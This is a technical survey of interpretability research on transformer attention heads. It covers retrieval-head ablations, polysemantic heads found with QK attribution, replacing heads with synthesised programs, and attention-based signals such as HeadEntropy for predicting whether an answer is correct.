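The table gives Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L scores on 800 NoLiMa questions that were not used to choose the heads. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.401 with all its heads working.

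| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score, standard needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle, NoLiMa | – | 0.148 |
| LOCOS, NoLiMa | 0.321 | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, but the model got nothing right without the 50 LOCOS heads, which are 4% of its 1,152 heads. Ablating the LOCOS heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

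The comparison between 0.000 and 0.292 makes attention look worse than it is, because LOCOS differs from the retrieval score in two ways. It measures what heads write, and it compares the needle with the rest of the text instead of looking for matching words. The third row of the table isolates the second difference by using the LOCOS formula with the attention weight $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$. Among the methods that chose heads on NoLiMa, replacing word matching with this comparison lowered the final score from 0.337 to 0.148. More than half of LOCOS's advantage over word matching on those texts therefore did not depend on measuring what the heads write.

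Attention did even better on some other models. It was about as good as LOCOS on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and better on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the 20 heads it chose lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the 20 chosen by LOCOS. LOCOS was clearly better on the other three models, including Qwen3-32B, where the score was still 0.346 after ablating 50 heads chosen by the attention-only version.

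Gema and colleagues checked whether LOCOS did worse on Gemma-3-27B because it ignores later layers. They corrected the score with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how the remaining layers would transform a vector. The corrected score closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but it picked worse heads for the first few ablations, so the cause remains unclear.

Researchers can therefore use attention to find many of these heads, but only if they already know where the answer is in the text. LOCOS also requires the correct answer token. Neither method can show which bright spots in an ordinary heatmap mattered. Methods for tracing an answer to its sources often learn from data how much weight to give each head.

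### Are these heads specific to retrieval?

Removing 50 important heads might break a model in general, so Gema and colleagues also tested the models on tasks that don't require looking anything up in a text, such as naming the country a city is in, answering popular trivia questions and adding two numbers. Performance stayed close to normal. They also subtracted the relative loss on these tasks from the relative loss on NoLiMa. A score of 1 would mean that removing the heads destroyed retrieval but didn't harm performance on the other tasks. LOCOS had the highest peak on this measure in all six models.

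The method might also be circular. It picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them would lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and found that performance on NoLiMa hardly changed.

This check is weaker than it seems. The ablation disrupts only where heads attend, so a head that raises the answer's logit by attending all over the text may still do so. A negative score can also mean that a head lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, in which case removing the head should help. Random heads from the same late layers would be a stronger control than the ones in this study, which came from the whole model.

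Some of the heads probably serve both literal and non-literal retrieval. Ablating them also lowered performance on ordinary copying needles in five of the six models, although the drop was always steeper on NoLiMa.

On longer reasoning tasks, the results depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which has questions such as where a football is after several people have moved it. But ablating the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, ablating heads chosen by the older retrieval score did more damage in OLMo-3.1-32B and both Gemma-3 models, perhaps because the task also involves a lot of literal copying.

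Individual LOCOS heads may not matter much. Gema and colleagues compared the LOCOS ranking with one from activation patching, in which they copied one head's activation at a time from a run with the needle into a run with it removed or scrambled. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Even two is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would rarely share any, but the overlap is still small.

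Self-repair could explain part of the disagreement, or LOCOS could be overrating heads whose output later layers cancel. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS picked several heads in the first layer that patching did not, and Gema and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied. They conclude that the top heads are important as a group, but that we shouldn't assume each one is essential.

### Finding the right image

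The gap between reading and writing also appears when the needle is a picture. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four vision-language models several images and asked about one of them, for example the one containing a zebra. They called a head a pointer if it gave the right image more attention than any other image. The best pointer in each model did so 87% to 92% of the time. Chance was 18%, and the typical head did little better.

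On a separate benchmark with ten images per question, the attention of a single head in each model identified the right image 79% to 84% of the time. CLIP and SigLIP, which are designed to match images with text, did so 57% and 65% of the time on the same questions. The comparison favours the head, which has access to detailed information about each image and to the text leading up to the word that identifies the right one.

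To find heads that also pass the information on, Park and colleagues trained a small probe on each head's output to identify the target among 1,200 images. They called the heads with the most successful probes "writers". The top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers shared only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model. Two random sets of 100 would share about nine, so pointing and writing are related, but most of the top pointers are not top writers.

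They then zeroed the output of up to 30 heads of each type while the model processed the question. Removing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that only pointed had a smaller and less reliable effect, and removing heads that only wrote had little more effect than removing random heads.

The probe shows only that a head's output contains information about the image, while LOCOS measures the output's effect on the answer's logit, which is closer to showing that the model uses the information. Neither result supports ignoring attention altogether. The heads that mattered most with images attended to the right place and also produced informative output.

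### Does it matter how concentrated retrieval is?

If only a few heads do most of the retrieving, researchers should be able to damage retrieval precisely, and that damage could be useful in training. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They found the retrieval heads with Wu and colleagues' score, made a copy of the model with those heads zeroed, and had both versions answer about 290,000 ordinary user requests. In one example, the masked copy was asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology and shortened its name to "Chengdu".

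They then trained the original model to prefer its own answers to the masked copy's, using direct preference optimisation. For a request $x$, the original's answer $y_w$ and the masked copy's answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the ratio of the good answer's current probability to its original probability increases relative to the same ratio for the bad answer.

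On HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens, even though the requests in the training data averaged only 64 tokens. The largest relative gains were on writing with citations, from 3.09 to 5.25, and on ranking passages by relevance, from 13.73 to 18.16. After training, the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads had risen by 0.051 on average, and those of the other heads by 0.001.

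Qwen3-8B gained only 0.89 points at the same length. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated the retrieval scores are. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer heads have high scores, so masking them makes the answers much worse and gives a clearer training signal. In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the scores are more spread out, so the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. They suggest developers could use the distribution of scores to predict whether RetMask will work.

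The paper's own results offer limited support for this. The table shows each model's gain over its original version. The figures in brackets show how far RetMask beat the same procedure with an equal number of non-retrieval heads masked, which better measures what the retrieval heads contributed.

| Text length (tokens) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.11 (1.69) | 0.57 (0.75) | 1.78 (2.60) |
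| 16,000 | 2.78 (1.37) | 0.45 (0.33) | 1.66 (2.51) |
| 32,000 | 1.06 (0.29) | 0.45 (1.67) | 1.07 (2.04) |
| 64,000 | 1.50 (1.01) | 1.35 (0.00) | 0.59 (2.41) |
| 128,000 | 2.28 (1.49) | 0.89 (0.14) | – |

Llama-3.1-8B has the largest overall gain at most lengths, but Olmo-3-7B-Instruct matches it at 32,000 tokens. In the bracketed comparison, Olmo is ahead at every length the two models share, which is the opposite of what the concentration account predicts. However, masking other heads made Olmo worse than it was before training, which makes RetMask look better in that comparison.

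A fourth model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, gained 0.16 to 0.68 points, but its retrieval scores aren't comparable with the others' because it writes out its reasoning before answering. Among the remaining three models, the most concentrated would have the largest gain a third of the time even if concentration had nothing to do with the gains. Ma and Okazaki give no correlation coefficient, and each result comes from a single training run.

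Llama may also have had an advantage in training, because Ma and Okazaki tuned the learning rate on it and used the same rate for the other models. They chose the threshold for masking heads separately for each model, which led them to mask 79 heads in Qwen3-8B, nearly twice as many as in Llama.

It is unclear whether retrieval heads were the best ones to mask in Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, masking random heads scored 45.86 in the main results, and RetMask, which masks retrieval heads, scored 45.62. A more detailed breakdown gives an average of 45.37 for random masking, but the seven task scores it lists average 44.89.

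Ma and Okazaki also corrected an error in the Olmo experiments and then found that RetMask worked on all the models. An appendix still reports limited success on Olmo-3 and attributes it to how retrieval is organised in the model, so they seem to have used the concentration account to explain a failure that the corrected experiments no longer show.

A larger sample of models could settle whether the pattern is real, but only with a better measure of concentration. The retrieval score records where heads attend when they copy, and LOCOS showed that such scores miss many of the heads that matter. A count like Venkatesh's heads-to-80%, applied to retrieval, would be a more direct measure.

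## Does a head do the same job on every text?

The label "retrieval head" comes from tests that always include a "needle", a planted piece of information for the model to find. Most text has no needle, so these tests can't show what the head does on it.

Even within the needle test, the active heads change from one word to the next. Lin and colleagues counted the heads in Llama-3.1-8B copying from the needle at each step of an answer. About 13 were active at a time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. They argue that no fixed list of heads captures this, partly because the overlap between the active heads and a fixed list falls from 0.35 to 0.12 when the list grows from 20 heads to 100.

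That fall is mostly due to the difference in set sizes. The score is the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in at least one of the two sets, so 13 active heads can't score above 0.13 against a list of 100. A score of 0.12 means that about 12 of the 13 were on the longer list. The active heads seem to rotate within a pool of about a hundred, with occasional exceptions.

Looking at a head on ordinary text is a harder test of its label. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this for four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Their tool, also called HeadVis, shows where a head attends across many passages and helps explain why. They conclude that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

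### Breaking an attention score into features

To explain why a head attends somewhere, HeadVis uses QK attribution, a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable properties, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of such directions. If the reading position has features $f_a$ with strengths $u_a$, and the position it reads from has features $g_b$ with strengths $v_b$, the attention score (before scaling) is

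$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} u_a v_b \; f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_b .$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The full version also has terms for a constant and for what the autoencoder did not capture.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs of features separately raised the attention score between the final "Mary" and "Sue". One pair was a "Mary" feature at the final "Mary" and a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". The other was aunt-or-uncle features at both positions. On a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the 3% to 10% of heads that mattered most. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

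QK attribution explains attention scores, which is not quite the same as explaining attention weights. Softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at all the others, so a head may attend to a word mainly because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### A head that matches rhymes

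The first HeadVis case is a "fuzzy" induction head. In a passage of verse, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam", but the passage has none. QK attribution shows that the head pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

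The head is therefore fuzzy only in where it reads. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words with their translations or antonyms, or match one word for a family member with another. These can still fairly be called induction heads, but the usual induction score is too narrow to detect them because it counts only exact repeats of a token.

### A head with three unrelated jobs

Earlier work had identified a head that helps the model keep track of the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it do three things:

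- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which is the behaviour already known.
- In long words that the tokenizer has split, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- In years, it attends from the last three digits to the "1" before them, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776".

These three behaviours account for most of the observed examples. The head's queries, keys and outputs also form separate clusters for each behaviour, which suggests that the differences exist in the head's computation and not just in a reader's interpretation. Researchers call a head with several distinct behaviours polysemantic.

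Even a correct description of a head can fail on untested inputs. When Luger and colleagues tested the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, though the years behaviour had seemed to cover 1000 to 1999. There had been no sign of a cutoff in the attention patterns or the QK attributions.

Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, so an ablation study that tested only line breaks might miss the head's role in handling years.

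### A head that may have one general job

The third head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. It pairs a feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with a feature for "correct answer", then copies the label of the right option. But none of the passages where the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question.

The head did something similar with different features in those passages. In code that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers, it matched features marking relevant content with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The relevant-content features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The line-width head shows no such grouping, since the features closest to its year features are all about years.

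Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single job, to identify what the text is about to mention again. They are right not to be fully convinced, because "relevant content" is vague enough to fit almost any example, and they don't yet have a description precise enough to test against every passage.

### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

The fourth head attends between places, people and teams, but tends not to when they belong together. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random choice would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

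The cause is visible in the head's weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for cities in other countries.

This explains the test sentences well but natural text only partly. Some of the head's strongest examples aren't about places, and others link places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gives a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which nothing about the word "a" could explain.

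QK attribution found that the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The passage is about a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had read from that name and written Zambia features at "a". Luger and colleagues then changed the country in the passage:

| Place named in the passage | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
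| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, Zambia's capital | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 is what we would expect from a head that suppresses matching pairs. But most of that fall, down to 0.27, also happens with a typical country that doesn't match. The gap between 0.27 and 0.08 is a better measure of how much the head suppresses Zambia. The unusually high figure for Ivory Coast remains unexplained.

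An attention map would show a strong link between "Ivory" and "a" but no sign of Zambia, because earlier layers had already mixed information between positions.

### How stable are heads in general?

Luger and colleagues chose these four heads because they were instructive, so they can't show how common each type is. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Oskin left out attention to sinks and sorted the rest of each head's attention into 12 operations according to where it landed, such as on the previous token or an earlier copy of the current one. One head was close to pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for 23% of the attention.

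These figures overstate how inconsistent heads are. Reading two to eight tokens back and reading nine to 16 back count as different operations, so a head that only gathers nearby words looks diffuse. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were nearly pure local readers. A head with one general job, like the answer-selection head, would also be split between several operations. The survey shows that few heads follow a single rule about position, but not that few have a single job.

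Some heads have quite stable roles. Oskin picked the 16 heads whose copying best predicted the next word on half of the novels, then repeated the selection on the other half. Thirteen heads were picked both times. Kamath and colleagues found heads that check whether a statement is consistent, and the same heads responded to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to "18+5=23?".

Other evidence suggests that some roles are more stable across texts than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied prompts that teach a task through examples. Induction heads and task-recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, but task-learning heads varied substantially. In Llama models, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads, chosen on film-review sentences, brought accuracy close to zero on three other datasets, one of which also contained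 film reviews. The same removal reduced accuracy less on two more datasets.

A head's label can change even when the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) drew new inputs for a single induction task and found that labels based on average attention agreed for 77% to 87% of heads. A label from one sample is therefore unstable, and possibly wrong, for roughly one head in six.

A head can also keep its job while relying on different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which signals make GPT-2's name mover 9.9 attend to the right name. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that feature can't identify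 it, and the head receives more general signals about repetition and structure. The head copies the right name in both cases, so its attention map would look much the same.

The clock-time head that failed to carry addition into a subtraction prompt was typical. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head clearly passed. The test detected a known reusable signal when the new prompt didn't state the task, but that signal couldn't override an explicit instruction. The heads' failures therefore don't prove that no such signal exists.

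### Why heads are harder to take apart than neurons

A neuron in an MLP writes along one direction, and its activation sets only how far it writes along that direction. If it responds to both Hebrew and car parts, later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart. A job spread over several units in this way is in superposition.

A head can write in many independent directions (64 in GPT-2 small). It can therefore put the results of unrelated jobs in different directions, and later layers can distinguish them without using another head's output. So a polysemantic head may or may not involve superposition. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their line-width head does.

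They suspect that some jobs are spread over several heads, so that none of the heads makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. GPT-2's three name movers wouldn't count, because each can be understood separately. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had sounded more confident in *Progress on Attention*, which describes preliminary work at Anthropic. They trained multi-token transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each use their own mixture of heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

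That is reasonable evidence that single heads are the wrong units. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because a mixture of heads is more flexible than one head and might fit better even without superposition. Jermyn and colleagues made an aggregate comparison, while Luger and colleagues want one specific behaviour that they can follow across several heads.

Several methods aim to find better units than heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, and the resulting features separated induction heads that match long sequences from those that match short ones. Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new attention patterns, each shared by a group of features, and is available for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features. These methods, like multi-token transcoders, give each feature a single output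 direction, so they split a head that copies any word into many features, although "copy the word" might be a better description.

Where heads read is the less settled half of the problem. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from simple pairs of query and key features, but struggled to match the originals with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. Even a perfect method might leave some units that no short description fits.

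### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) are more optimistic in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave examples of a head's attention to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They did this for 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the predicted and actual weights at every position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program puts all the weight on the first word, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. A perfect match scores 1. With the best program for each head, the average score was 0.69 in GPT-2 small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in Llama-3.2-3B, although an appendix gives 0.61 and 0.67 for the first two.

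They then ran the models with the programs' weights in place of the heads' own, starting with the best matches. The smallest average rise in perplexity they report for replacing a quarter of the heads is 16%, on simple children's stories, the same kind of text they had used to write the programs. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by over 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the choice of program matters.

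Hayes and colleagues also report that replacing 30% to 40% of a model's heads with programs caused no significant drop on multiple-choice tests. This is limited evidence that the programs captured what those heads do, because deleting the same heads worked about as well in GPT-2 until half were gone, and in TinyLlama until a third were gone. Many of the easiest heads to imitate are attention sinks, which do very little and can be imitated well by the program "attend to the first token". The programs were more useful in Llama-3.2-3B, where replacing heads gave better perplexity than deleting them at every level tested.

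Sinks may also explain why the scores rise with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have narrower jobs, whereas Kadem and Zheng think that each head performs more functions in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found more sink heads in larger Llama models, which would raise the scores whatever the other heads were doing.

The programs are also less specific to their heads than the method might suggest. For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all heads in TinyLlama, a program written for another head matched better than the head's own program. The programs replace only the attention pattern, so they don't explain what the heads output.

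Because the programs take only text as input, they would do poorly on a case like "Ivory" and "a". *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) tested an even simpler substitute, a head's average behaviour for each pair of token types. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average left the loss unchanged. The losses with and without the replacement began to differ at about the time induction appeared. In a fully trained model, a head's behaviour depends on more than which words are present, and the size of the difference in loss is one way to find the heads for which context matters most.

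### Models with few attention weights or none

All of these methods need softmax attention, and some newer models use little of it. Linear attention drops the softmax and keeps a running matrix $S$ instead:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad o_i = S_i\, q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j .$$

The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, which saves memory. But the model never calculates a weight for any particular earlier word. A researcher can work out the products $k_j \cdot q_i$ afterwards, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. The entropy of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, for example, isn't defined. Many designs also let old information fade or overwrite it, so a word's contribution depends on everything the model has processed since.

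Hybrid models keep softmax attention in some places. Qwen3-Next uses it in one layer out of four, so its attention maps cover only a quarter of its layers. *HydraHead* (2026) argues for mixing the two kinds of attention within a layer, because it found layers of Qwen3-1.7B that contain both heads that matter for long texts and heads that are easy to replace. If designers kept softmax attention only for the long-text heads, the remaining attention weights might be more informative than average, but they still wouldn't show what the model carried forward in its running matrices.

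## Does sharper attention predict a correct answer?

If attention tends to be more diffuse when a model is wrong, software could flag answers with diffuse attention for a person to check. This needs only a correlation, so it could work even if nobody knows what the model's attention heads do. HeadEntropy, a method Ostmeier and colleagues built on this idea, ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well in some models but hardly better than chance in another.

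### How HeadEntropy scores an answer

The method first measures how easily a training update could change where a head attends. It uses the trace, or diagonal sum, of the matrix of softmax derivatives described earlier, which equals $1 - \sum_i \alpha_i^2$. The trace is 0.67 for equal thirds, 0.46 for weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only 0.04 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. In the last case, a small change in the head's scores would barely move its attention.

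Ostmeier and colleagues hypothesise that correct answers rest on associations that training has reinforced until the attention patterns behind them have settled. They expect wrong answers to rest more often on patterns that further training would still change. In their example, a parent asks whether a feverish child weighing 24 kg can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet. The model works out a sensible dose for the weight but overlooks that doctors avoid giving aspirin to feverish children. On their account, training has settled the heads that link weight to dose, but not the ones that should link it to the danger.

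HeadEntropy scores an answer by computing the trace for every head at every token, averaging over the tokens and then over the heads, and flipping the sign so that a higher score predicts a correct answer. This adds less than 1% overhead to running the model because the model has already computed the attention weights.

### Does learning settle attention?

Ostmeier and colleagues tested the hypothesis on five checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They ran each checkpoint on 1,000 trivia questions with the right answers supplied. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they ranked the questions by how much the probability of the right answer had changed. They classed the top tenth as learned and the bottom tenth as unlearned, and used the rest as a control group.

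On the learned questions, the trace was lower than the control group's at all four steps, by 0.0035 in the pooled results. On the unlearned questions, it was similar to the control group's. A difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$), but it is tiny compared with the gap of 0.21 between three equal weights and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The result supports the claim that attention sharpens as a model learns an answer. It doesn't show that sharp heads resist further change. Testing that would require checking whether the sharpest heads at one checkpoint changed least by the next. As Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge, the trace measures how far a head's attention weights move for a given change in its scores, but the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure.

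### Results without training

The score was tested on five models and five datasets. The datasets cover trivia (TriviaQA), questions that combine facts from several passages (HotpotQA), medical multiple choice (MedMCQA), checking claims against evidence (FEVER) and mathematics (MATH). The table gives the AUROC for HeadEntropy and four other scores that need no training.

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
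|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Stated certainty | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |

The attention score, from the 2024 method LLM-Check, is the average logarithm of the attention weight each token gives to itself. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the model's own output. HeadEntropy had the highest average and beat each method it was compared with in at least 17 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, though Lookback Lens beat it on TriviaQA and FEVER.

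The results vary much more between models:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| Attention score | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.740 | 0.501 |
| Token entropy | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| ICR | 0.271 | 0.421 | 0.465 | 0.773 | 0.522 |

HeadEntropy was clearly the best score on the three Qwen3 models. On Gemma-4-12B it was slightly behind the attention score and further behind ICR, which tracks how each layer updates the residual stream. On Llama-3.1-8B it was close to chance, and only token entropy was useful. Llama is the only one of the five models that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, but Ostmeier and colleagues don't establish why HeadEntropy did poorly on it.

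One of HeadEntropy's advantages is that its score is always read in the same direction. ICR's 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B would be 0.729 if low ICR values were read as predicting a correct answer. ICR therefore carries information there, but a user without labelled examples wouldn't know whether high or low values indicate a correct answer. The attention score has the same problem. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) associates hallucinations with higher attention scores, while *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats tokens' weaker attention to themselves as the possible warning sign.

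Other groups also found that the attention score performs close to chance on Llama-3.1-8B. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.59 on six question-answering datasets. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.50 to 0.55 on question answering, summarisation and translation. The attention score's better average in the HeadEntropy study therefore comes from the models that reason before answering.

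### What a trained probe adds

Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe that takes a separate value for each head. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.867, about the same as a probe on hidden states (0.868) and higher than one on Lookback Lens features (0.818). On datasets it hadn't been trained on, its AUROC fell to about 0.74, no better than simply averaging the values across all heads.

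The untrained score does better than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says it matches a hidden-state probe on unfamiliar datasets, but that probe scores only 0.62 in the detailed results. The untrained score appears to match HeadEntropy's own probe instead.

The probe may partly be learning about formatting. The HotpotQA prompt specifies an answer of one to five words, but Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 48 tokens. The test requires an exact match, so a correct but wordy answer counts as wrong. A probe could do well on HotpotQA partly by recognising wordy answers, which would be little help on another dataset.

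### Is the signal in a few heads?

The untrained score weights every head equally, so its success can't show that a few heads carry the signal. In one of two tests to locate the signal, Ostmeier and colleagues trained probes on the final layer, then added earlier layers five at a time. AUROC rose over the first few additions and levelled off well before every layer was included.

They also computed SHAP values, which divide the credit for a probe's predictions among its inputs. The layers with above-average credit were, on average, between a third and just over half of the way through the model. If middle layers matter most but late layers are nearly enough on their own, different layers probably carry overlapping information. In OLMo-2-1B, the heads with the highest entropy, meaning the most diffuse attention, carried the most predictive signal. This makes some sense because a head that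 always puts nearly all its weight on one position can't vary much between right and wrong answers.

Binkowski and colleagues tested heads one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, attention scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers in 80% of heads. With thousands of questions, even a very small difference can be significant, so this doesn't mean that most heads are useful detectors.

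Averaging attention scores across heads can hide information about whether an answer is correct. On the same answers where the ordinary attention score was close to chance, a probe given each head's score separately reached 0.75 to 0.84. HeadEntropy shows a similar gap on Llama, where the plain average got 0.536 across datasets but a trained probe got 0.879 on TriviaQA. When Llama is wrong, attention may sharpen in some heads and become more diffuse in others, so the changes cancel in the average.

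### Treating attention as a network

Binkowski and colleagues' own method, LapEigvals, treats each attention map as a network in which tokens are linked by attention weights. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian, which can reveal features such as bottlenecks. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are simply the entries on its diagonal. In a text of $T$ tokens, the value for token $i$ is

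$$z_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u \ge i} \alpha_{ui} \;-\; \alpha_{ii},$$

the average weight it receives from itself and later tokens, minus the weight it gives itself.

| Reading from | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Token 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average received | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| $z$ | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |

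Token 2 has the highest value because token 3 attends to token 2 more than to itself. The first token can't score above zero because all its attention weight must go to itself.

LapEigvals takes up to 100 of the largest values from every head, compresses them and trains a probe on them. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across the six datasets. Probes that used all layers beat those that used the best single layer, again suggesting that the information is widely spread. Like the other probes, it did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, scored 0.786 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.889 for one trained on TriviaQA.

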